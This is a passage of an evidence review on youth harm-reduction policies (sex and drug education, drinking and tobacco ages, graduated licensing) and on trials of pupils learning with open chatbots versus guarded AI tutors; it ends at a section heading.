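The evidence is against the concern that explaining how to use a condom encourages teenagers to have sex by suggesting that adults expect it. The US Community Preventive Services Task Force, an independent expert panel, used the review by Chin and colleagues to look for such an effect. In a finding published by CDC, the federal public health agency, it reported that comprehensive programmes reduced both the share of pupils having sex and how often they had it. Teaching teenagers to pace a night's drinking raises the same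 concern about alcohol. The STAMPP trial found less heavy drinking and no significant difference on its secondary outcomes.

Most of this evidence comes from programmes that also tell pupils to wait or say no. Underhill, Operario and Montgomery (2007), in *Systematic Review of Abstinence-Plus HIV Prevention Programs in High-Income Countries*, studied programmes that present abstinence as the best protection and also encourage condom use. They report that some critics worry that promoting condoms undermines the abstinence message, while others worry about the reverse. They found no sign that promoting abstinence weakened the advice about condoms.

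In the trial by Jemmott and colleagues, pupils who learned only about safer sex, without advice to wait, were the least likely to remain abstinent. Among them 48% did, compared with 53% of those who had lessons on other health topics. Each group had fewer than 90 pupils, so the 5-point gap could easily be chance, but the result is too little evidence to reassure a parent who worries that such lessons encourage sex.

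A 2024 review, *Facilitators of and obstacles to practitioners' adoption of harm reduction*, reports that most harm-reduction studies with young people concern alcohol and few concern cannabis. It also reports that school programmes in Britain and Canada encouraged safer attitudes and reduced harm. Alcohol may be a special case, since most adults drink it and few parents expect their children never to drink.

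### What the more successful lessons had in common

Skills practice has the best support. The interactive drug programmes, the Australian alcohol lessons and STAMPP all had pupils rehearse what to do in a difficult situation. Both abstinence and harm-reduction teaching can include this practice. Many of the interactive drug programmes taught pupils to refuse drugs, as D.A.R.E. did, and STAMPP taught refusal too. STAMPP's control schools taught their usual lessons rather than an equally good abstinence course, so we can't tell from the trial whether pupils drank less because of the harm-reduction message or because the lessons were better.

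More hours don't make up for poor lessons. The federal abstinence programmes offered children more than 50 hours and did not measurably change their sexual behaviour, while STAMPP's ten lessons took less than seven hours. Very brief programmes don't seem to work either. *The promise of long-term effectiveness of school-based smoking prevention programs* lists visiting speakers, one-day events and poster competitions among the approaches that fail. New York's two AI lessons a year would total about six hours by the end of high school, about as long as STAMPP but spread more thinly.

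Timing probably matters as well. The federal programmes mostly ended before high school, when far more pupils start having sex, and D.A.R.E. ended years before most pupils would encounter drugs. STAMPP's lessons came as drinking was becoming common. About 8% of pupils reported a recent bout of heavy drinking at 11 or 12, and 26% of those in schools without the programme did at 14 or 15, on a slightly different measure. *Internet-Based Universal Prevention for Students and Parents* describes an Australian programme that teaches pupils about alcohol and cannabis between the ages of 12 and 14, before harmful habits develop. But none of these trials gave the same lessons at different ages, and the Brazilian 7th-grade course, taught at about the same age as the Australian one, seemed to do harm.

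Correcting pupils' beliefs about their peers may help, but its effect is hard to isolate because the interactive drug programmes combined it with other methods. The federal evaluation found that having friends who supported abstinence predicted later abstinence. At the start, nearly all the children had such friends. Four years later, the typical teenager said that only two of their five closest friends still supported abstinence, and the programmes had not slowed this decline in the long run. Friends may influence each other, but teenagers may also choose friends who agree with them, as in the Australian survey about leaving social media.

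Parents' rules may matter more than what schools teach. In a Dutch trial, alcohol lessons alone did not change pupils' drinking, but lessons combined with advice to parents did, apparently because parents set stricter rules. McKay and colleagues cite a review in which nine of ten programmes that worked with both children and parents reduced substance use. In STAMPP, however, the effect on drinking probably came from the classroom, because only 9% of eligible parents in Northern Ireland and 2.5% in Scotland came to the parents' evening. British shops are also banned from selling alcohol to children, so even the lessons that assumed some pupils would drink were taught alongside a restriction.

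## Age limits and staged permission: alcohol, tobacco and driving

Abstinence lessons mostly failed to change what teenagers did, but that is weak evidence about whether age limits work, because lessons try to change what teenagers want, while age limits make something harder to get, usually by threatening sellers with penalties. The evidence that age limits on alcohol save lives is much stronger than the evidence for any lesson on sex, drugs or drinking. It is less clear how much harm age limits prevent rather than postpone.

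### What happens at the 21st birthday

Between 1970 and 1975, 29 American states lowered their drinking age, according to *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age* (Toomey, Rosenfeld and Wagenaar, 1996). In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that allowed sales to people under 21, and by 1988 every state had complied. A review of more than 49 studies, summarised in *Environmental and Contextual Considerations*, found that alcohol-related crashes rose by 10% when states lowered the age, and fell by an average of 16% among people under 21 when states raised it to 21.

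States that raised the drinking age may have become tougher on drunk driving at the same time. Carpenter and Dobkin (2007), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, avoided this problem with a regression discontinuity design, the method that Barnes and colleagues used for Australia's social media limit. They compared people just before and just after their 21st birthdays. Most other influences on death rates change gradually with age, so a sudden jump at 21 is probably due to the law. To measure the jump, researchers fit one trend to people under 21 and another to people over 21, then calculate the gap between the two trends at the birthday.

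Carpenter and Dobkin found that the number of days on which people drink rises by 21% at the 21st birthday and the death rate by 9%. Dividing 9 by 21 suggests that 10% more drinking days lead to about 4.3% more deaths. Deaths in motor accidents rise by 14%, suicides by 15%, and alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related deaths by 30%. Deaths from internal causes, which a few weeks of extra drinking should hardly affect, barely rise, according to Conversable Economist's *The Case Against Reducing the Drinking Age* (2011), a blog post on the pair's later work.

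The design would mislead if something else changed at 21. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use* raises the possibility that young people drink more because they are leaving college or starting full-time work, but people don't all do that on their 21st birthday. DeSimone (2017), in *Alcohol-Induced Deaths and the Minimum Legal Drinking Age*, repeated the analysis with newer data and found no consistent jumps at other ages between 17 and 25. At 21, deaths directly caused by alcohol jumped by 30–50%, much as in the earlier analysis, but he did not find a clear rise in suicides, so the suicide result is less secure than the others.

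Injuries follow the same pattern as deaths. *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Morbidity in the United States* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2017) found that emergency department visits rise at age 21 by 71 per 10,000 people a year, and hospital admissions by 8. *The Mechanisms of Alcohol Control* (Carpenter, Dobkin and Warman, 2016) found that Canada's legal drinking age of 18 or 19 reduces deaths among young men but has much smaller effects on women.

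Conversable Economist reports that lowering the American drinking age to 18 would cause about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 people aged 18 to 20. With roughly 13 million Americans of that age, that is about 1,000 deaths a year, close to the older estimate in *Environmental and Contextual Considerations* of 700 to 1,000 lives saved. DeSimone's estimate of at least 79 lives saved a year is far lower, mainly because he counted only deaths whose death certificates name alcohol as a direct cause.

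These benefits come from a limit that young people often break. If drinking days rise by 21% at the 21st birthday, the limit reduces drinking days among people just under 21 by only about 17% (1 − 1/1.21). In 2008 a group of American college presidents argued that the law made drinking among students more dangerous. Carpenter and Dobkin (2011) replied in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health* that it clearly reduces both drinking and its main harms.

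*Minimum legal drinking age and educational outcomes* (Bagues and Villa, 2025) compares Spain's regions, which raised their drinking age from 16 to 18 at different times. Drinking among 14- to 17-year-olds fell by 7–17%, and exam performance rose by 0.04 SD, or about 1.6 percentile points. The regions often restricted advertising and entry to bars as well, so the higher age may not have caused all of these changes.

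### Deaths prevented or deaths postponed

Dee and Evans (2001), in *Behavioral Policies and Teen Traffic Safety*, raised the possibility that if people learn to handle alcohol mainly by drinking it, a higher drinking age might delay the dangerous period of learning instead of removing it. In 1977, states whose drinking age had been 21 since 1971 had a second peak in traffic deaths at age 21, while in states with a drinking age of 18, the death rate peaked at 18 and fell steadily at older ages.

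To test the idea, they compared traffic deaths among people in their early twenties whose states had different drinking ages when they were 18. A limit of 19 instead of 21 raised traffic deaths among 18- and 19-year-olds by 5.2%. But people who had lived under a limit of 19 then had 7.5% fewer deaths at 22 and 8.9% fewer at 23. In an average state, that is about 3.6 extra deaths a year at 18 and 19 and 3.9 fewer at 22 and 23. On these figures, raising the age from 19 to 21 delayed deaths by a few years and prevented almost none overall.

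There are good reasons to doubt this. A limit of 18 should give people more practice than a limit of 19, yet its apparent benefits at ages 22 to 24 were smaller and could all be due to chance. Only two of the study's nine estimates for these ages were statistically significant. Dee and Evans suggest that 19-year-olds learn faster because their parents supervise them less, but also call the evidence for a limit of 18 only suggestive.

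Later studies mostly suggest the opposite. *Does the Minimum Drinking Age Reduce or Delay Traffic Mortality?* (2014), a conference paper, compared people who could drink at 18 with people who had to wait until 21. The higher limit reduced traffic deaths at 18 and did not increase them between the ages of 21 and 23, so total deaths between 18 and 23 fell. A national study described in *Environmental and Contextual Considerations* found that people who grew up with a limit of 21 also drank less from 21 to 25, when they could drink legally.

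The conference paper found no significant fall in traffic deaths at 19 and 20, perhaps because people who can drink at 18 get used to alcohol. If so, the jump in deaths at the 21st birthday may exaggerate the benefit of a drinking age of 21 over the full three years. However, Conversable Economist notes that the figure of 8 deaths per 100,000 also fits the evidence from changes in state laws, which should already reflect any such adjustment. Some deaths may only be postponed, but most of the lives saved at 18 to 20 do not seem to be lost later.

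### Raising the tobacco age to 21

The US government raised the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21 in December 2019, after many cities and states had already done so. *Do State Tobacco 21 Laws Work?*, by Hansen and colleagues, used difference-in-differences on surveys from 2009 to 2019 and found that state laws cut smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. *US Tobacco 21 Policies and Potential Mortality Reductions by State* converts these results to a fall in smoking of about a third (interval 15% to 53%).

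Other estimates vary. Davies, Bogdanovica and colleagues (2024), in *What is the Relationship Between Raising the Minimum Legal Sales Age*, reviewed 23 studies and judged the evidence moderate for 18- to 20-year-olds but low for 11- to 17-year-olds. Of the 34 estimates, 16 significantly favoured the higher age limit and one favoured the lower limit. The rest were not significant or were not tested for significance. In a study that reported school grades separately, smoking fell by about a quarter in 12th grade (age 17 or 18) but did not clearly change in 8th or 10th.

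The most recent pooled estimate is less encouraging. *Expanding the evidence base* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combined seven estimates from four studies and estimated that the laws cut smoking by 1 percentage point, with an interval from a 3-point fall to a 0.3-point rise. But it pooled everyone aged 11 to 20, including children who hardly smoke and could not legally buy cigarettes even before the laws, so the average could be compatible with a 3-point fall among 19-year-olds.

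All seven estimates come from people's own reports, and a 19-year-old may be less willing to admit to smoking once she can't legally buy cigarettes. Sales figures don't have this problem, and Davies and colleagues found moderate evidence that cigarette sales fell too.

Tobacco age limits seem to work by stopping people from taking up smoking. *Beyond Tobacco Prevention* reports that Hansen and colleagues found no sign that more smokers quit. *Tobacco 21 Laws, Prenatal Smoking, and Birth Outcomes* (Flynn, 2025) found no reduction in smaller numbers of pregnant women smoking. If age limits mainly prevent new habits, that supports Barnes and colleagues' suggestion that Australia's social media law may do most for children who have not yet started using social media.

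### Graduated driver licensing

Driving is the clearest case of staged access, because nearly everyone will eventually drive and learning to do it takes practice. American states began introducing graduated driver licensing in 1996. A learner may drive only with an adult in the car. A restricted licence then lets her drive alone, but typically not late at night or with several teenage passengers. A full licence removes these limits.

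Graduated licensing has stages because the first months of driving alone are the most dangerous for drivers of any age, and the danger is greatest for the youngest (Shults, Olsen and Williams, 2015, *Driving Among High School Students*). Between 2004 and 2013, the number of American drivers aged 16 to 19 in fatal crashes fell by 55%, from 5,724 to 2,568. Graduated licensing probably contributed, but cars also became safer, and teenagers drove less and got their licences later.

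Better evidence comes from comparing strong licensing systems with weak ones. Many researchers have found fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds under strong systems, according to *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20*. But Masten and colleagues (2011) and a later team also found more fatal crashes among 18-year-olds under those systems.

Masten and colleagues suggest a reason. In most states the stages apply only to new drivers under 18, so a teenager who dislikes the restrictions can wait until her birthday to avoid them. She then starts her most dangerous months of driving with little or no supervised practice. Another possibility is that 18-year-olds who went through the stages are less ready to drive at night and with friends because they have done less of both.

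Ohio's crash records fit the first explanation. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* reports that people who got their licence at 18 had the highest crash rates over the next two months and over the next year. Those who got it at 16 or 17, after compulsory training and under the staged rules, had significantly lower rates. But the researchers didn't know how many miles anyone drove, and the younger drivers were still under restrictions that kept them off the road at risky times. Almost none of the 18-year-olds had taken the training, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of age.

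If waiting explains the extra crashes at 18, the problem is that the rules let people who wait skip the practice. Raising the driving age to 18 without requiring practice would make this worse, since every new driver would be untrained. States could instead apply the learner and restricted stages to all new drivers, whatever their age.

### Does drinking with parents teach moderation?

*Australian parents' attitudes, perceptions and supply of alcohol to adolescents* reports that many parents assume a teenager who drinks at home under their supervision will drink more sensibly later. The learner's permit is based on similar reasoning. Parents are the most common source of alcohol for Australian adolescents.

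Mattick, Clare and colleagues (2018), in *Association of parental supply of alcohol with adolescent drinking, alcohol-related harms*, surveyed 1,927 Australian adolescents and their parents every year from about age 13 to 18. They asked who had given the adolescents alcohol in the past year, then looked at their drinking a year later. Binge drinking meant more than four standard drinks on one occasion. The table shows odds ratios relative to adolescents who had received no alcohol from anyone, adjusted for many characteristics of the child, family and friends.

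| Who supplied alcohol | Binge drinking | Any alcohol-related harm | Symptoms of alcohol use disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parents only | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Other people only | 5.6 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Parents and others | 4.8 | 4.3 | 5.8 |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if 10% of adolescents who were not supplied with alcohol binge drank in the following year, about 22% of similar adolescents whose parents supplied it would.

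Parents who supply alcohol can't ensure that they are the only source, so they can't rely on the table's finding that alcohol from parents alone predicts less trouble than alcohol from friends. Parental supply doubled the odds that an adolescent would get alcohol from someone else a year later. At the last survey, 73% of adolescents whose parents had supplied alcohol had binged in the past year, compared with 32% of those whose parents had not, even though about half of the second group had got alcohol elsewhere.

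We can't tell from these figures whether parents caused the difference. A mother may start buying beer for her son because he already drinks at parties and she would rather know how much. Mattick and colleagues list adjustments for friends' drinking and the adolescents' own smoking, but not for the adolescents' earlier drinking. Almost none of the adolescents in the "nobody" group drank that year, so part of the gap is between drinkers and non-drinkers.

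The study also doesn't test supervision itself. The analysis ignores amounts and settings, so a sip of wine at dinner and a crate of beer for a party both count as parental supply. The adolescents came from somewhat better-off families than average, and results could differ in countries where young people drink less. Still, the researchers found no sign of the protection that parents hope for. The Dutch trial that reduced drinking by combining lessons with advice to parents also gives some support to stricter rules at home.

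The same cohort allows a test of postponement, because some members waited until 18 to drink. Clare, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Does alcohol use and related harm differ*, followed the cohort to age 23. Those who started at 18 increased their drinking faster than earlier starters, as a theory of pent-up demand would predict, but they never reached the levels of the early starters' worst years. At 20, those who had first tried alcohol at 12 drank 57% more than those who had started at 18 and suffered 73% more kinds of alcohol-related harm. By 23, heavy drinking and harm had declined in all groups, and many of the differences had shrunk.

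Children who try alcohol at 12 probably differ from those who wait in ways that surveys don't measure. On the other hand, Clare and colleagues excluded everyone who had not started drinking by 20, the group that had benefited most from waiting.

### Conditions that helped these limits work

Governments can enforce age limits on alcohol and tobacco by licensing, inspecting and fining shops, which is harder to do with a free chatbot. Li and colleagues describe a study in which state Tobacco 21 laws had no overall effect on adolescent smoking, but laws that required licences, set penalties for violations and allowed stricter local rules did reduce it. Control weakens once the product leaves the shop. In the last survey of an Australian study, when the adolescents were just under 18 on average, 57% had received alcohol from their parents in the past year.

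The deaths were also easy to count because death certificates cover the whole country and record age and cause. Researchers could therefore detect a rise of a few deaths per 100,000 people. A small fall in teenagers' anxiety after Australia's social media limit would be far harder to detect.

Young people also gave up little compared with the harm they avoided. Carpenter and Dobkin estimated that each drink costs an 18- to 20-year-old about $15 in expected death and injury, and costs other people another $2.63, according to Conversable Economist. A drink would have to be worth over $15 more than its price to the drinker for the benefit to outweigh the risk. The case for age limits is easier to make for cigarettes.

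Driving doesn't meet this last condition, because teenagers need cars to get to school and work. In 2013, 76% of American high school pupils aged 16 or over had driven in the past month. States could have prevented more crashes among 16-year-olds by banning them from driving, but they chose to let teenagers drive under restrictions.

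## Schoolwork with generative AI: no access, open chatbots and guarded tutors

In schoolwork, AI can do the practice for the pupil. A 15-year-old stuck on an equation can ask ChatGPT where her method went wrong and try again, or she can paste in the question and copy the answer. Her teacher sees correct homework either way, but the pupil practises solving equations only if she tries again herself.

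Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, model a student who can use AI as a tutor or have it write her essay. Without AI, she learns from both reading and writing, and even if she cares only about her mark, she has to learn something to earn it. If she uses AI as a tutor, she learns more from each minute of reading. If AI writes the essay, her mark no longer depends on what she knows, so she has less reason to read or write. The effect of having AI depends on how much she uses it in each way.

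The lost effort matters because working out answers is a good way to learn. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) cites a psychology review which found that practice tests, including exercises like homework, improve performance much more than the same time spent on other kinds of study.

Work that a pupil does with AI therefore shows little about what she has learned. Researchers have to measure her unaided performance, meaning how she does on a test without AI. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues point out in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* that several earlier studies let students use AI in the final test, so the scores partly measured the AI.

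### Maths practice in Turkey

The clearest school comparison comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), in which nearly 1,000 Turkish high school pupils practised maths in randomly assigned groups with an open chatbot, a guarded tutor or no AI. The open chatbot looked like ordinary ChatGPT and gave full answers on request. The guarded tutor was a chatbot instructed to give hints designed by teachers and withhold solutions. Both ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023. After practising, all three groups took an exam without AI.

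| Group | Practice scores, compared with no AI | Exam scores, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Guarded tutor | +127% | No detectable difference |

The 17% loss sounds larger than it was because marks were low to begin with. Pupils without AI averaged roughly 31 out of 100, so the loss was about 5 marks. Contractor and Reyes convert it to 0.19 SD, which would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 42nd percentile. That is still a lot to lose from a single practice session. According to Strömberg and colleagues, the pupils who did worse in the exam did not think they had learned less.

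The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam results almost the same as they would have been without AI (−0.01 SD). It prevented the harm seen with the open chatbot, which is a good reason to prefer it if pupils will use AI anyway. But the trial gives schools no reason to expect better exam results from the guarded tutor than from practice without AI.

Students took the exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so the trial can't show what happens after months of use. Strömberg and colleagues also note that the researchers had loaded the practice problems into the system, which made it easier to get answers than it would be at home. Current models are much better at maths than GPT-4 was, so they should explain better but also complete more of the homework. The trial didn't test which of these matters more.

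Other experiments have found the same gap between assisted and unaided performance. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 and let some of them use OpenAI's Codex to write code. Those with Codex did 1.67 standard deviations better during training, but about as well as the others when tested without it. A week later they were somewhat ahead on one kind of task, though the evidence is marginal. So an open tool doesn't always harm learning, but pupils' results while using it are a poor guide to what they have learned.

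*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found the gap in adults too. Researchers randomly gave 75 students on a mathematical proof course early access to an AI chatbot and homework feedback, while 78 others had to wait. The students with early access scored about 2.6 points higher on homework. On the midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early-access group averaged 70 and the others 72, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

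### Reading with a chatbot

An open chatbot may also weaken learning when there is no answer to copy. Kreijkes and colleagues asked 405 English pupils aged 14 and 15 to study two short history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Every pupil studied one passage using only a chatbot. For the other passage, some took notes without it and the rest took notes with the chatbot open. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, and was instructed to define words, explain ideas and summarise. Three days later the pupils took an unannounced test.

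The 184 pupils who took notes without AI averaged 10.8 out of 20 on factual questions about the passage they took notes on and 8.8 on the passage they studied with the chatbot, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. On inference questions, they averaged 4.9 and 4.0 out of 12. The 160 pupils who took notes with the chatbot open did only slightly better than they did with the chatbot alone (9.7 against 9.0 on the factual questions). Comparing the two groups suggests that notes alone worked better than notes with a chatbot, though the researchers did not design the study to test this.

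The study shows that the chatbot was worse than note-taking, a good study technique, but it can't show whether the chatbot was worse than simply reading the passages, because no group did only that. Pupils, however, rated the chatbot as more helpful than note-taking, and 42% preferred it, while 27% preferred notes. Half of the reasons pupils gave for preferring the chatbot alone to the chatbot with notes were that it did the work for them.

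### Homework that nobody supervises

Experiments like these are short, and researchers choose the tool. In the largest study of what pupils do with AI on their own, Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in one county in central China for 30 months. They used scores from monthly closed-book exams and data from a digital homework system that recorded when pupils opened and submitted each assignment. In June 2025 the researchers asked pupils when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey. The study then used difference-in-differences to compare pupils who started using AI with pupils who never did.

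Six to ten months after pupils started using generative AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. Their exam scores were 20% lower. Pupils who had started at least two years earlier scored 24% lower on the high school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college entrance exam. Entrance exams cover several years of material, which may be why those losses took longer to appear.

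#### Who lost

The losses were concentrated among pupils who finished their homework fastest. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% spent less than 50 minutes on an assignment, faster than even the fastest pupils without AI. These fast finishers got high homework marks and very low exam marks. AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time. Their homework marks were higher, so they were probably using AI for it. Their exam results before AI had been about average.

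Few pupils kept up long homework hours once they had AI. *the 50 percent problem*, an essay about the study, quotes an email in which Strömberg says that only 20 AI users ever spent 75 minutes on homework, each in a single month. The essay argues, fairly, that nobody should treat such pupils as evidence of AI's promise. The larger group who spent 50 to 65 minutes isn't much evidence of it either, since they did no better in exams than pupils without AI. But this group's results suggest that using AI need not harm a pupil who still spends that long on homework.

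Exam losses also rose with hours of AI use, from about 5% for pupils who used it for less than an hour a week to 30% for those who used it for five hours or more. Pupils in grades 7 to 9 lost 24%, compared with 17% in grades 10 to 12. Teachers told the researchers that older pupils had more supervised work and more limits on AI. The third of pupils who were strongest before AI lost 24% and the weakest third lost 16%, so AI narrowed the gap between them by lowering the strongest pupils' results more.

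#### How far to trust the Chinese result

Pupils chose when to start using AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. A boy who loses interest in school might stop studying and start copying from a chatbot in the same month. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives another example, a child whose parents move away for work. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils without AI had a fall as large as the average AI user's. They also found that before users started, their scores were nearly identical to those of pupils who never used AI. These are good reasons to think such events explain only a small part of the result.

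The size of the loss is harder to accept. Pupils saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week on their main homework, out of 42 to 44 hours of study, yet their exam scores fell by a fifth. The researchers suggest that pupils who copy weekend homework probably copy smaller assignments too and then get less out of lessons. They also say their estimate is close to the 17% loss in Turkey, but percentage losses depend on the average mark. Measured in standard deviations, the Chinese loss in maths was 0.84, more than four times the Turkish one and enough to move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to the 20th percentile. Both estimates may be right, because months of copying could do much more damage than one session. Still, the study is stronger evidence that unsupervised AI use harms learning than it is of the size of the harm.

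The loss in exam scores five months after pupils started using AI also shrank, from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025. The researchers suspect that pupils or teachers were adapting.

#### American maths homework before and after ChatGPT

American evidence points the same way and doesn't depend on what pupils remember. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths programme, to compare word problems, which pupils can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things around on the screen. If pupils had become quicker at maths, or the programme had changed, they should have spent less time on both kinds of problem.

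Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, pupils sped up only on word problems, so the time they spent on them fell relative to graph problems.

| Level | Change in time on word problems |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 | None detectable |
| Middle school | −9% |
| High school | −31% |
| College | −27% |

In college placement tests, the change disappeared when someone was supervising. FutureEd notes that the researchers could not see whether students used AI, but finds it hard to think of another explanation.

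The researchers also looked at whether students remembered what they had practised. In supervised college placement tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems (interval 2% to 44%). If 60% of students used to get a question right, about 53% would now. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. This is fairly good evidence that college students know less about the problems AI can do for them, but ALEKS has no equivalent test for school pupils.

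The ALEKS figures cover all pupils, whether or not they use AI, while the Chinese estimates are for pupils who had started using it. The age patterns seem to conflict, since younger pupils lost more in the Chinese study, but the small change in middle school in the ALEKS figures may only mean that fewer pupils there used AI for maths.

### When an open chatbot helped

The strongest counter-evidence comes from adults. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the students were allowed to use any AI tool and had ChatGPT already open on their screens. About 70% of that half used AI. All the students then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

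The students with access to AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher in a second session a week later. In that session they also scored 0.24 SD higher on essays written without AI. The second-session results fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the interval for the test runs from about zero to 0.44 SD. Some of the gain on the first test may come from cheating, because students with AI were more likely to break the rules during it. The researchers estimate that cheating explains 17–22% of that gain, and they saw none in the second session.

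The time limit probably explains most of the difference from the Chinese result. In the lab, both groups worked for nearly the whole 35 minutes, so students who saved time on writing spent it reading and searching. A 13-year-old who finishes her homework in 25 minutes can stop and play Roblox. Contractor and Reyes give this as the reason their result doesn't imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

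The Middlebury students were also unusually likely to use AI sensibly. Their average score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, was about 1386 out of 1600. They knew a test was coming and could win money for correct answers. Most used ChatGPT mainly to explain things, and only 9% of those who used it had it do the work for them throughout.

That 9% did very well on the first essay, but on a test a week later they scored 0.24 SD below students without AI. Students who used ChatGPT for explanations scored 0.24 SD above students without AI. This fits the model well, but 9% of the users is only about six students, and the users chose how to use ChatGPT. Students who ask for explanations may remember more anyway.

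Contractor and Reyes also collected 14 other randomised experiments that tested students without AI after they had studied with it. The average gain was 0.19 SD, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Only five involved school-age pupils. The rest tested university students, including medical and dental trainees, who have strong reasons to learn the material, so the average is weak evidence about homework in 8th grade.

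### AI in lessons and tutoring sessions

The school trials with the best results used AI under a teacher's supervision. De Simone and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 759 secondary pupils in Nigeria to practise English with Microsoft Copilot in after-school sessions led by teachers, or to a group without AI. Copilot was an ordinary chatbot, and the teachers supplied the guidance. Pupils who used it gained 0.24 SD in English skills and 0.21 SD on their regular school exam. The extra time spent on English may have helped as much as the chatbot.

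In Sierra Leone, a Google team randomised 48 maths classes in grades 7 and 8. Half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning, a mode that works through problems with the pupil, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. These classes' scores on a test without AI rose by 0.26 SD compared with classes that had ordinary lessons. About a fifth of the 1,763 pupils who enrolled are missing from the analysis. Google was testing its own product, but the team had registered its plans in advance.

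Two trials at a Chinese high school were less encouraging. In both, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave grade 10 physics pupils AI hints or feedback on regular homework for five weeks. The pupils' exam scores were 0.03 to 0.21 SD higher, depending on the version, but none of the gains was distinguishable from zero.

The table lists the randomised trials with school pupils that compared AI with no AI and then tested everyone without it. The last column gives the change for a pupil in the middle of the distribution.

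| Study | Pupils | Tool | Unaided score (SD) | Percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Turkey, high school | Open GPT-4 | −0.19 | −8 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Turkey, high school | Guarded GPT-4 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Ages 10–17 | Open code writer | −0.05 | −2 |
| De Simone and colleagues | Nigeria, secondary | Copilot, led by teachers | +0.21 to +0.24 | +8 to +9 |
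| Google's LearnLM team | Sierra Leone, grades 7–8 | Gemini Guided Learning in lessons | +0.26 | +10 |
| Dai and colleagues | China, grade 10 | Hints and feedback on homework | +0.03 to +0.21, not significant | +1 to +8 |

The two clear gains came from Nigeria and Sierra Leone, where AI may have added more because pupils had less help without it. Neither trial included a group that used an open chatbot without a teacher, so the trials can't show how much supervision contributed.

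The most detailed study of a guarded tutor in British schools involved even more supervision. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a maths learning platform, studied 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform either showed a pre-written hint or opened a chat with a tutor. Half of the chats were with a human tutor. In the rest, LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted each message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it.

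When pupils then moved on to a new topic, those who had chatted with LearnLM got the first question right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those who had a human tutor and 56.2% for those who had only a hint. LearnLM was clearly better than hints, but its 5.5-point advantage over human tutors has an interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so the two may be equally good. The tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's 3,617 messages with little or no editing, and a later check found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

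The trial is good evidence that AI can help a tutor, especially one handling several pupils at once. It doesn't show how a child would do alone with a chatbot, because a qualified adult read every message before it was sent. It also had no group that went without help.

### Does steering pupils away from answers work?

Comparing two versions of the same tool is the best way to find out whether guardrails help. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did this, and in four of them, students steered towards doing more of the work themselves later scored higher. In Turkey, students who had used the guarded tutor scored 0.18 SD higher than those who had used the open chatbot. Adding notes to the chatbot raised the English pupils' scores by 0.13 to 0.14 SD. Hou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit, 0.78 SD, from giving undergraduates a structured sequence of prompts for studying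 engineering, but the trial had only 95 students. In the fourth experiment, written guidance alone raised scores by 0.22 SD.

Both exceptions come from universities. Bassner and colleagues (2026) compared a scaffolded programming tutor with unrestricted ChatGPT in a 90-minute exercise. Students using either tool did better on the exercise than students without AI, but learned no more. Franco and colleagues (2026) found that written advice made students paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam scores.

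The English and Turkish trials matter most here because only they clearly involve school pupils. In both, steering worked better than leaving pupils alone with a chatbot. But in Turkey it only brought pupils back to the level of those without AI, and in England notes without a chatbot seemed to work best. Steering therefore reduces the harm from AI more reliably than it makes AI useful.

Simply making students wait for help may not work. Fischer and colleagues (2025) gave university students in Berlin a GPT-4 tutor for studying economics. Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the textbook. Students who had to read for ten minutes before using it scored 0.13 SD higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

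### What a guarded tutor should do when a pupil is stuck

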